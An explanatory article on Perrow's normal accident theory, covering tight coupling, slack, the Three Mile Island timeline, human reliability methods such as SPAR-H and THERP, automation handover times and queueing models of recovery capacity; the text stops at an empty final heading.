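# Tight coupling, slack and recovery time in normal accident theory

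## What are tight coupling and a normal accident?

Normal accident theory tries to explain why some technologies have serious accidents even when the people who build and run them take care. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999). The theory is based on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or hard-to-understand ways. Tight coupling is a condition in which steps cannot be delayed, their order and method are fixed, and there is little to spare, so a failure in one part quickly spreads to others. Perrow argued that a system with a lot of both will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could foresee. He called this a normal accident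 or, interchangeably, a system accident.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they happen often. As he wrote in *Normal Accidents*, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Perrow restated the argument in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia entry. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so every part will fail at some time. Parts here include procedures, operators, supplies and the surrounding environment as well as equipment. Designers know this and add backups, buffers and alarms, which deal with most single failures. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures combine in a way that no designers or trainers anticipated, which gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before anyone has worked out what is wrong.

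### Interactive complexity

Most interactions in any plant or organization are what Perrow calls linear. One step leads to the next in the expected order, and a person watching can tell what a failure will do. Complex interactions are ones that nobody intended, or that somebody once intended but everyone has since forgotten. An unplanned interaction can still be linear if it is easy to see. A crane operator who sees the cable give way above a boiler knows what will happen next, although no production plan includes it. Because the danger is obvious, he normally avoids swinging loads over the boiler.

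The accident on the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis is an example of a hidden interaction. According to *Normal Accidents*, the ship was heading up the Mississippi near New Orleans when it grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed at the wrong position and depth. The wreck happened to gash the ship where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked through a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Later, a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions and gave up on that part of the ship because they concluded that there was explosive gas behind the door. The explosions came from three small, nearly empty gas cylinders that someone had sensibly stored just inside the door and that had burst in the heat.

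Perrow lists the features that make such connections likely. Parts sit close together, or several depend on one component, which allows common-mode failure (several parts failing at once because of something they share). Subsystems interconnect and feed back on each other. Controls serve more than one purpose. Instruments give only indirect measurements, and people understand the process only in part. For example, a chemical plant that saves energy by using waste heat from one stage to warm another creates such a connection.

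All of this is a matter of degree. Even the most complex systems have mostly linear interactions and only a few complex ones. Extra safety devices do not reliably remove the complex interactions. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who complained that engineers responded to common-mode failures by adding components, even though the added complexity was itself a source of those failures.

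### The marks of tight coupling

Complexity explains why people fail to understand an accident in time, and coupling determines how much time they have. *Normal Accidents* lists the signs of coupling.

The first feature of tight coupling is that processes cannot wait. Reactions in a chemical plant are almost instantaneous, and staff cannot pause them to confer. In a loosely coupled system, work can wait until someone attends to it.

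The steps in a tightly coupled system must also happen in a fixed order, so B has to follow A. In a loosely coupled system, people can reorder the steps and do the second job while they fix a problem with the first.

A tightly coupled system also has only one way to reach its goal. Perrow calls this "unifinality", in contrast to the "equifinality" of loosely coupled systems, which offer many routes to the same result. Unifinality is different from a fixed sequence. A process may allow some reordering of its steps and still depend on a single overall method, leaving operators with no alternative when that method fails.

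Tightly coupled systems have little slack, meaning time, people, materials, capacity or alternative methods beyond what normal operation needs. A loosely coupled organization can waste supplies and working hours without much harm, but a tightly coupled one needs the right quantities of supplies and its staff in place.

The last feature of tight coupling concerns buffers, backups and substitutes, and much of the theory depends on it. Both tightly and loosely coupled systems have them, but in a tightly coupled system someone must have thought of them beforehand and built them in. Examples are the emergency coolant pumps of a nuclear plant, or a wall between the core and the source of coolant. In a loosely coupled system, people have a fair chance of finding a substitute on the spot, such as by borrowing a machine, calling in a colleague or doing the job by hand. The remedies available in a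 tightly coupled system are therefore largely fixed once the design is finished. Designers can provide only for the failures they imagine, so they will not have provided for an unforeseen combination of failures.

Perrow accepts that people can sometimes improvise a recovery in a tightly coupled system. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that weren't designed to cool the core. One soon failed in the intense radiation, but the other ran for days, until natural circulation could take over. Loose coupling gives people a chance to recover but doesn't guarantee that they will. Perrow also noticed that designers of loosely coupled systems, sensing that operators can always improvise, tend to leave out even quite obvious safety devices.

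According to a *Book Review* on an Ohio University site, a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly compared with human thinking. Perrow's first article on the subject, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), gives an example of a fast system. The  steam generators in the plant's Babcock & Wilcox reactor could boil dry two or three minutes after losing their water supply, compared with 15 and 30 minutes in two designs from other firms. The Babcock & Wilcox design was commercially attractive because the reactor could keep running when the turbine shut down, which avoided expensive downtime. The company gave up this feature after the accident.

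### The chart

Because the two properties vary independently, Perrow made them the axes of a four-cell chart. *Accidents, Normal* places about two dozen kinds of system on it.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam gives way, engineers can see what has happened and what will follow, but they cannot keep the failure from spreading to other parts. Dam accidents are component failures, and warning saves lives. Perrow contrasts the Vaiont disaster in Italy, which killed thousands without warning, with the failure of the Teton dam in the United States, where a few hours' notice kept the deaths to a handful.

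A university has many unexpected interactions, and values them, but it is not tightly coupled. It can temporarily replace an absent teacher or dean, students can take courses in various orders, and the administration can delay or retract a mistaken decision. An assembly line has neither unexpected interactions nor tight coupling. A breakdown in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end, and when the line stops, the half-built products stay where they are.

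In a nuclear plant, operators cannot see the process directly and rely on indirect instrument readings while it keeps moving. Aircraft belong in the same cell. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins retells a case from Perrow's book in which a chafed bundle of wires happened to run behind a coffee maker on an airliner at 35,000 feet. A short circuit to the coffee maker sent a large current through the bundle and started a fire. It also disabled warning lights, landing flaps and the antiskid system, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

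The chart's axes have no units. It records Perrow's judgement, and a system's position can change. He thought air traffic control had become less tightly coupled as separation rules and fixed routes came in. A system's position also depends on where one draws its boundary. Princeton University Press, which published the 1999 edition of the book, reported that Perrow regarded the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived, as the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. Two years later, he conceded in *Accidents, Normal* that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. Many Y2K failures occurred, but they stayed isolated, partly because people had put so much effort into repairs and were watching for problems. He concluded that the theory suits single, hard-wired systems such as a plant or an aircraft, and that these may be only loosely coupled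 to one another.

### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

In the type of reactor at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. There it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, and the steam drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of water with steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they inferred it from the level in the pressurizer.

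Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was running at 97 percent power on 28 March 1979 when, 36 seconds after 4 a.m., its feedwater pumps began to stop. Water had probably leaked into the air lines that worked the valves of a water purifier, which had already happened at least twice at the plant. Within two seconds the turbine shut down automatically. The reactor coolant heated up and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let off pressure, as designed. At eight seconds the control rods dropped into the core and fission stopped. Radioactive decay, which operators cannot switch off, went on producing about 6 percent as much heat as before.

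The relief valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and coolant began to pour out of the reactor. The President's Commission on the accident, often called the Kemeny Commission, found that the valve's indicator light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

Three emergency feedwater pumps had meanwhile started, and at 14 seconds an operator noted that they were running. No water reached the steam generators, because a valve on each of the two supply lines was closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed. Nobody knows why the operator missed the other light. The steam generators had boiled dry by about a minute and 45 seconds.

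At two minutes the emergency cooling system came on automatically and began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. This was the right response, but the operators soon reversed it. Their readings conflicted. Pressure in the reactor was falling, which suggested a leak, while the water level in the pressurizer was rising, which suggested too much water. They had been trained to fear the second condition because a pressurizer that fills completely, or "goes solid," makes pressure hard to control and can damage the plant. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. A minute or so later the remaining coolant began to boil inside the reactor. The steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer, so its level kept rising as the reactor emptied.

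At eight minutes someone discovered the two closed feedwater valves, and the other operator, Craig Faust, opened them. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but it took up attention. There were other signs of a leak. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building. The pipe leading from the relief valve was hot, but the crew attributed this to a small leak that had kept it hot for weeks. About a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes, and Perrow notes that the computer printout fell as much as an hour and a half behind events.

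Shortly after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators, again following their training, shut off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later, which ended forced circulation through the core.

At 6:22 a.m. the crew closed a backup valve behind the stuck one, ending a leak that had lasted two hours and 22 minutes. *Accidents, Normal* credits the insight of a "fresh arrival" and says that without it the whole core could have melted. The testimony is less clear about whose idea it was. Frederick said at one point that a supervisor coming on for the next shift had suggested it, and at another that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. A Babcock & Wilcox representative remembered asking about the valve on a conference call shortly after six. The idea seems to have come late, and quite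 possibly from someone who had not spent two hours working from the first explanation.

The damage continued after the valve was closed. The operators did not restore the full emergency flow for almost another hour, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core was uncovered. Perrow later wrote that more than half of the core melted.

Perrow counts four failures in this accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Judging by the record, these appear to be the leak that stopped the pumps, the closed feedwater valves, the stuck relief valve, and that valve's indicator light, which the utility had added after the valve failed on an earlier occasion. Perrow says any one of these failures alone would have been easy to handle.

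According to Perrow, the President's Commission put most of the blame on the operators, while consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blamed the equipment design, the presentation of information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow's term is "retrospective error", a decision that counts as a mistake only once somebody understands the accident. His view has good support in the President's Commission's own finding that the plant's procedure for a stuck relief valve did not say that coolant would keep escaping unless someone closed the backup valve.

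A very similar failure happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. The same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling for the same reason. But the plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the crew found the open valve before the core was damaged. One pair of cases proves little, but this one fits the theory. The reactor had far less heat to remove, which gave the operators enough time to correct their mistake.

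The warning from the Ohio plant did not reach the Pennsylvania plant. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to alert other plants. The memo circulated inside the firm, but nothing came of it until after the accident. Perrow observes that each plant was tightly coupled internally, but the industry as a whole was loosely coupled. In his view, this loose coupling protects organizations from each other's troubles but also makes it harder for news of those troubles to spread. He doubted that linking all the plants closely would help, because operators would receive more signals than they could handle.

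### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow regards component failure accidents as far more common than system accidents, and as preventable. In a component failure accident, a part fails and the consequences follow an expected path. For example, a valve bursts or a designer underestimates a load, and it is clear afterwards what to fix. *Accidents, Normal* argues that these accidents persist because production pressure causes small failures, investigators with an interest in the result find it convenient to blame operators, and owners can pass much of the cost of an accident to the public.

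Whether a disaster is a normal accident does not depend on its size. Perrow did not count the best-known catastrophes of the 1980s as normal accidents: the gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He wrote that in each, designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes that they could clearly have avoided. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) added the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 to these exclusions, after the plant's owner admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In his view, complexity and coupling had made these events worse but had not caused them.

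This admission narrows the theory a good deal, because most of the deadliest accidents are not the kind Perrow considered inevitable. The line between normal accidents and others is also hard to draw. In 2012 Perrow defined a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe". Yet he had written in the encyclopedia entry that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard, and he reported in his 1981 article that the plant had left three auxiliary feedwater pumps out of service for two weeks, against federal rules. He argued that an accident would have happened eventually even with the best of efforts. The events of one morning cannot show whether that is true, and critics have made this objection in several ways.

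### What Perrow wanted done

Perrow thought better training and management could not prevent normal accidents, partly because tight coupling and complex interactions call for different people to be in charge. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only those at the top can see the whole system. Complex interactions call for local control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. *Accidents, Normal* finds no clear solution for an organization that needs both at once, short of massive redesign. A rival school of researchers, who study organizations with very good safety records, is more hopeful.

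Perrow argued that if a complex, tightly coupled system could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land, society should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it completely to make its interactions more linear and its coupling looser. According to Collins's summary of the book, Perrow would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but he thought other systems were beneficial enough that people should keep improving them and accept that some accidents will still happen. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, he still held that existing nuclear plants should be abandoned, arguing that operators could not break them up into modules, an arrangement he preferred because a failure in one module does not spread to the next.

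Some of Perrow's proposals are more modest. He saw no engineering need to keep pools of spent fuel on top of reactors, where a power failure could trigger an accident. He also wanted dangerous plants located away from cities and their owners to pay the full cost of accidents. Redesign usually reduces output, though. Perrow wrote that Canada's reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The American design came from the navy, which had used it in smaller reactors that didn't have to produce large, continuous output. To make electricity cheaper, the power companies had scaled it up to a size he considered unsafe.

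## How much time do people need to notice and undo a mistake?

Whether people can stop a failure from spreading depends on how much time they have and how much they need. The available time runs from the first detectable sign of the failure to the point after which nobody can prevent or undo the harm. The required time is how long people need to notice the failure, understand it, decide what to do and do it. If the required time is longer, recovery fails even if people make no further mistakes. Tight coupling shortens the available time, and interactive complexity lengthens the required time.

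Since the 1970s, engineers who assess nuclear plants have used human reliability analysis to estimate how likely people are to fail at a given task. They include these estimates in a plant's overall risk calculation, along with the failure rates of pumps and valves.

### What the two times include

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) divides a human response into detection, understanding, decision and action, and adds coordination when several teams take part. Detection means noticing a cue or gathering information. Understanding, which other methods call diagnosis, means combining the information into an account of what is happening.

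Each step includes time that an analyst can easily overlook. A worker may have to walk to an instrument before reading it, or wait for a reading to settle into a trend before drawing a conclusion from it. A decision may have to wait for approval from someone higher up, and an action may begin with finding tools and keys. The NRC method also counts the time the plant takes to respond, so the required time ends only when the plant reaches the safe condition. Starting to cool a reactor is quick, but reaching a safe temperature takes much longer because there are limits on how fast it may cool.

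The NRC starts counting available time when the system produces a cue and the operators acknowledge it. It stops counting when a key measurement, such as a water level, would cross its safety limit if nobody intervened. If a failure gives no sign for the first twenty minutes, operators therefore have twenty fewer minutes to respond. NRC staff have applied the method to a confined-space scenario with only 60 seconds available.

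People can sometimes also undo a mistake they make during the response, and the NRC method sets four conditions for counting on this. They must be able to return to the step that went wrong, which rules out irreversible actions. A cue must reveal the mistake, at least one person must have the job of watching for it, and the cue must come early enough to leave time for the correction. The NRC staff add that no second chance is fully independent of the first, since whatever misled people before may still be misleading them.

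### A worked example

The central quantity in the method is the probability of being too late:

P(too late) = P(required time > available time)

Both times vary, so the calculation uses a range of values for each. The following example is illustrative and does not describe any real plant. Suppose that half of all crews would deal with a certain failure within 10 minutes, and that required time follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. Suppose also that the standard deviation of that logarithm, which measures how much crews differ, is 0.8. If the available time is a fixed number of minutes, A, then:

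P(too late) = 1 − Φ(ln(A / 10) / 0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The table also shows the result for a much narrower spread of 0.28.

| Available time | Chance of being too late, spread 0.8 | Chance of being too late, spread 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | about 1% | less than one in a billion |
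| 30 minutes | 8.5% | about 4 in 100,000 |
| 15 minutes | 31% | 7% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 1 minute | 99.8% | almost certain |

With the wider spread of 0.8, cutting the available time from 60 minutes to 30 makes failure about seven times as likely because of the slow crews, even though the typical crew needs only 10 minutes. One crew in twenty needs more than 37 minutes at this spread, compared with 16 minutes at a spread of 0.28.

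Some evidence supports the lognormal shape, in which most crews finish at around the same time but a few take far longer. According to the NRC, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared four distributions with recorded completion times for operator actions, and the lognormal fitted best. The spread of 0.28 also comes from those records, which cover actions inside nuclear control rooms. The NRC warns that this figure may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in a plant. The wider spread in the example is an assumption, meant to represent an unrehearsed failure. If crews differ that much when a failure is unfamiliar, estimates from practised drills will make recovery look much safer than it is.

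Uncertainty about the available time also matters. The conference paper *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability from the Convolution* (2024) warns that single-value estimates can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions. In the narrow case with exactly 30 minutes available, the chance of being too late is about 4 in 100,000. If the available time is instead lognormal, with a median of 30 minutes and the same spread of 0.28, the chance rises to about 3 in 1,000. Crew response times are unchanged, so the increase comes from the occasions when a slow crew faces a fast-moving failure.

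The NRC notes that a crew that responds slowly to one problem in an emergency has less time for the next, and queues and overload can make this worse.

Having enough time does not guarantee success. The NRC method therefore calculates a second probability, that people will go wrong even with sufficient time, and combines the two:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(error despite enough time)) × (1 − P(too late))

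Errors caused by hurrying count toward the first probability, because the second assumes that people work at a normal pace. The distinction is useful for analyzing Three Mile Island, where the crew had many minutes to close the backup valve but misunderstood what was happening.

### The THERP and SPAR-H figures

Long before the current NRC method, Swain and Guttmann published standard figures in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). One table in their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), gives the probability that control-room staff will fail to diagnose an abnormal event within a certain time.

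SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC also uses, adapts those figures. It starts with a basic error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, then multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, training and available time. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) matched the two sets of figures for time as follows.

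| Time to diagnose the event | THERP probability of failure | SPAR-H description | SPAR-H multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.0 | Inadequate | None; failure is certain |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 | Barely adequate | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | Nominal | 1 |
| 1 hour | 0.001 | Extra | 0.1 |
| 1 day | 0.0001 | Expansive | 0.01 |

For a plant that is shut down or at low power, SPAR-H allows a range of 0.1 to 0.01 in the last row for diagnosis. The "nominal" half hour follows a nuclear industry rule of thumb for how long operators should have before they must act.

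The probabilities fall by exact factors of ten, which suggests rounded judgement more than measurement. Between 20 and 30 minutes the THERP figure drops tenfold, while the worked example's drops only from 19 percent to 8.5 percent. After the first hour the THERP figure falls slowly, and the chance of failure is still one in 10,000 after a day, when the lognormal curve would be practically at zero. A small remaining risk seems reasonable, since a crew convinced of a mistaken explanation may not use the extra hours to question it.

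Boring and Blackman report that SPAR-H's developers used expert judgement to decide which THERP task best matched each general level, and to supply values where THERP had none. The 1995 version gave no extra credit for having more than 30 minutes, but later versions did. Boring and Blackman say that the multipliers for favourable conditions generally came from expert judgement, with no direct link to data, though the two for extra time match rows in THERP. The THERP time table covers diagnosis, but SPAR-H applies the same multipliers to physical actions. The developers acknowledged that the conditions may not multiply one another's effects.

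Other methods also depend on judgement, to varying degrees. One NRC procedure estimates the chance of failed diagnosis from curves of failure against time, which its developers built from simulator data. The NRC's version of IDHEAS for plants running at power took its error probabilities from a structured panel of experts. The agency has since collected human-error data in 27 tables, and NRC staff say two of them cover how required time varies. Hunter, Pan and colleagues report that the NRC is exploring a move from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA. In *P-203*, a training course for the NRC, Boring and Gertman (2016) say that error probabilities would ideally come from operating history and observed performance, but that analysts realistically have to derive them from models and expert estimates.

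The figures are therefore better for comparing situations than for predicting how often a particular crew will fail. For example, SPAR-H multiplies the error probability by 50 when instruments are missing or misleading. With half an hour for diagnosis, this raises the probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.5. Doubling the time to an hour lowers it only to 0.05, still five times the figure for a crew with good instruments and half the time. On the method's assumptions, an accurate valve indicator could reduce the risk of failure more than the extra half hour.

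The effect of stress is harder to estimate. The probability of failed diagnosis under extreme stress is 0.25 in THERP and 0.05 in SPAR-H. Boring and Blackman note that there is little data, partly because researchers cannot ethically expose people to the kind of threat operators face in a real emergency.

### How design sets the available time

Training and better displays can shorten the time people need to notice and undo a mistake, but the time they have depends mostly on the plant's physical design. Three Mile Island, like other Babcock & Wilcox plants, used once-through steam generators, which turn feedwater into dry, superheated steam in a single pass and hold comparatively little water in reserve. By Perrow's figures, these could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes for those of two competing designs.

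With a median required time of 10 minutes and a spread of 0.8, the illustrative distribution implies that about 96 percent of crews would fail to restore feedwater within two and a half minutes, about 31 percent within 15 minutes, and 8.5 percent within 30. All three figures assume equally skilled crews. At Three Mile Island, somebody found the closed feedwater valves at eight minutes. If Perrow's times are right, that would have been soon enough to keep the steam generators from drying out in the designs that allow 15 or 30 minutes.

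The comparison has limits. Backup pumps normally restore feedwater automatically, so the time a steam generator takes to boil dry limits operators only if that fails. Boiling dry also does not immediately damage the core, and at Three Mile Island the delay reduced the crew's early margin but did not decide the outcome.

After the accident, NRC staff concluded that Babcock & Wilcox reactors were uniquely sensitive to disturbances in the feedwater and steam system, according to the NRC's *Task II.E.5*. These disturbances could cause the reactor to cool too much or too little. The NRC required the owners of plants under construction to propose changes to equipment and procedures that would reduce these effects, and considered requiring the same of existing plants.

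### How people catch errors

Handbooks express failure to recover as a single probability, but psychologists have found that how people detect an error depends on its type. A slip is an action that departs from a sound intention, such as pressing the wrong button. A mistake is a faulty intention, such as choosing the wrong remedy because one has misread the situation.

In *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), Abigail Sellen used diaries of people's errors to distinguish several ways of noticing them. People may notice the wrong action while they are doing it, notice only its result, or find themselves unable to continue, as when a key will not turn in the wrong lock. Only the first way can reveal an error before it has had any effect. The second depends on a visible result, so a system that hides or delays the effects of an action also delays detection.

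Mistakes are harder to catch than slips because the action matches the plan. In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason brought together experiments by Antonio Rizzo's group and others in which people caught nearly nine in ten of their slips but only about seven in ten of their mistakes. The tasks were fairly simple and gave quick feedback, so people would probably catch fewer errors in an emergency.

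In 1984 David Woods reported a much larger gap in a study of simulated nuclear emergencies. Experienced crews caught about half of their errors in carrying out actions but none of their errors in diagnosing the state of the plant, which only people from outside the crew noticed. The numbers of errors were small, but the result agrees with what happened at Three Mile Island, where the decisive idea may well have come from someone who had just arrived. It also supports the NRC's caution about second chances. A colleague who has watched the same screens and accepted the same explanation adds little protection, while a newcomer can judge the situation independently but needs time to catch up.

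People can respond to an error before they fully understand it. Lisette Kanse and Tjerk van der Schaaf studied near misses in the chemical industry and described recovery as detection followed by explanation and countermeasures, in either order, so workers can limit the damage first and look for the cause afterwards. In 1999, Tom Kontogiannis distinguished between returning a system to its earlier state, moving it to a temporary stable state, and reaching the original goal by other means. A temporary stable state gives people time to find a better solution, but one may not exist. A driver can often pull over, but a reactor keeps producing heat after it has shut down.

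### Why supervising automation lengthens the required time

In many modern systems, a machine makes most of the routine decisions and people mainly watch it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this leaves people badly prepared to recover from a failure. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate, which in practice means watching for trouble and taking over when the machine can no longer do the job.

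Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour before their attention fails. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the first visible sign comes when the controls can no longer compensate. This leaves people less time to correct the fault.

Operators who control a process by hand learn its condition as they work. Bainbridge observed that operators in manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no such period and must act on very little information. Their manual skills may also have faded from lack of use. A person cannot check each step of a machine that works faster and uses more information than they can, so they can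 only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, in which operators rarely need to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge based her argument on process control, and her paper included few measurements of its own. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of the argument in 1995 with a navigation task in which people had help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the system failed, people who had relied on it heavily took longer to decide, and they had understood the situation less well before the failure. Keeping people involved in the decisions reduced this loss of understanding. The task was artificial, but the delay appeared in the time people needed to understand the situation, which fits Bainbridge's argument.

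Automated driving allows more precise measurements, because researchers can time how long drivers take to respond to a request to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had only been watching the road and about 6 seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to about 26. A system that allowed only the median time would give half its drivers too little time.

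Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. The NRC method counts this effect as an error caused by time pressure. The effect also means that a fast response alone is not evidence of recovery.

Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after automation handed over to them. The NRC's rule counts time until the system is back in a safe condition, so the required time here would be closer to those 35 to 40 seconds than to the time needed to take the wheel, although a driver may avoid a crash well before that. All of these drivers also had a familiar task to return to and a road they could see. An operator facing an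 unexplained failure has to work out what the task is, which is why handbooks for nuclear plants allow half an hour instead of the seconds allowed in driving studies.

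## How does slack create time, and how does it run out?

The time available for recovery often depends on how much of something a system holds in reserve. If the stock is B, and the system loses it faster than it replaces it by a rate r, the stock lasts:

T = B / r

Suppose a tank holds 6,000 litres of cooling water and a process draws 500 litres a minute from it. If the supply to the tank fails completely, the tank is empty in 12 minutes. If a damaged pump still delivers 400 litres a minute, r is only 100 litres a minute and the water lasts an hour. The tank still runs dry if nothing else is done, but people have five times as long to find a solution.

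People rarely get to use the whole of B/r. An alarm that sounds when the tank is half empty leaves them only six of the twelve minutes. The stock also keeps draining while people decide what to do. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, retell a case from an aircraft carrier that Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts had described earlier. One night an unusual number of aircraft developed mechanical problems while waiting to land, and as they waited they burned the fuel that was their buffer. The carrier's crew eventually sent the one in the worst condition to an airfield on the mainland, but it ran out of fuel on the way and both pilots had to eject.

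### Spare capacity and backlogs

A team that checks work has a buffer too, in the form of working time that it does not normally need. Suppose a team can check 10 items an hour and usually receives 8. The items might be laboratory samples, insurance claims or actions that AI agents propose. One day 20 extra items arrive at once. The team can use only its spare capacity to deal with them:

time to clear the surge = extra backlog / (capacity − arrival rate) = 20 / (10 − 8) = 10 hours

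If the team usually receives 9.5 items an hour, the same surge takes 20 / 0.5 = 40 hours to clear. The organization gets 19 percent more work checked, but recovery takes four times as long. Raising the load from 9.5 to 9.9 adds only about 4 percent more work and makes recovery take five times as long. The last few points of utilization lengthen recovery the most because recovery depends on unused capacity, which falls from 20 percent to 5 percent and then to 1 percent.

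Queues also form without any surge, because items arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. The simplest standard model of this is the M/M/1 queue, in which items arrive at random at an average rate λ and a single server, here the whole team, deals with them at an average rate μ. The time each item takes varies randomly, following an exponential distribution. When λ is below μ, the mean time from an item's arrival to the end of its check is:

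W = 1 / (μ − λ)

If the team takes items in order of arrival, the chance that an item takes longer than a time t is e^(−(μ − λ)t). This is the chance of being too late when somebody has to catch a mistake within t. The table uses a capacity of 10 items an hour.

| Items arriving per hour | Mean time to finish checking an item | Share of items that take over an hour | Time to clear 20 extra items |
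|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 0.7% | 4 hours |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 14% | 10 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour | 37% | 20 hours |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 61% | 40 hours |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 90% | 200 hours |

A check takes six minutes on average in every row, so the rest of the time is waiting. A manager who measured only the time the team spent on each item would see no difference between the first row and the last.

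### When a backlog slows people down

This arithmetic assumes that the team works at the same pace however long the queue gets. If it does, every backlog eventually clears as long as arrivals stay below capacity. Rudolph and Repenning built a computer model without assuming a constant pace, drawing on case studies of disasters and psychological research on stress.

Work in their model consists of interruptions, meaning unexpected events from outside that stop people from completing an action or a plan. All of them are events that people already know how to handle. The model counts each one by the number of mental steps it requires, so an aircraft with severe mechanical trouble counts for much more than a routine arrival. Interruptions that nobody has dealt with pile up, and the backlog determines how much pressure people are under:

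desired rate of work = interruptions pending / time in which people want to clear them

stress = desired rate of work / normal rate of work

actual rate of work = normal rate of work × f(stress)

The function f is shaped like an upside-down U. Up to a point, stress makes people work faster. Beyond it, they lose track of what is pending, fixate on one view of the situation and make more errors, so they resolve fewer interruptions. Interruptions they handle wrongly stay in the backlog.

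Rudolph and Repenning first doubled the arrival rate for one minute. The backlog grew, the simulated organization worked faster, and everything returned to normal. They then raised the arrival rate by 120 percent, again for one minute. The rate of work rose at first but then fell below the arrival rate, and the backlog grew without limit even though the extra arrivals had stopped.

A simplified version of the checking team shows why such a threshold exists. Suppose the team completes 10 items an hour while its backlog is under 30, but only 7 an hour above that because people lose track and repeat work. If 8 new items arrive each hour, a backlog of 29 shrinks by two an hour and is gone in less than 15 hours, while a backlog of 31 grows by one an hour indefinitely. To recover, somebody has to bring in help, reduce arrivals to below 7 an hour, or remove enough items to bring the backlog under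 30.

In Rudolph and Repenning's model, the rate of work rises smoothly with stress to a peak and then falls. The tipping point is the level of stress beyond the peak at which the falling rate of work equals the rate at which work arrives. This point moves closer as the normal workload rises, and when an organization already works at its maximum rate, even the slightest addition sends it into decline. High utilization therefore slows recovery and also reduces the size of the surge from which people can recover.

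Irregular arrivals have a similar effect. Two simulations had the same average arrival rate, but the variation was twice as large in the second. The first organization survived, while the second coped for more than fifty minutes before a cluster of interruptions pushed it past the tipping point and it collapsed within a few minutes. Rudolph and Repenning then ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variation. Even at the lowest level, survival times ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes, so an organization that has run well for a long time can still collapse after a chance cluster of interruptions.

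### Collapse without a novel failure

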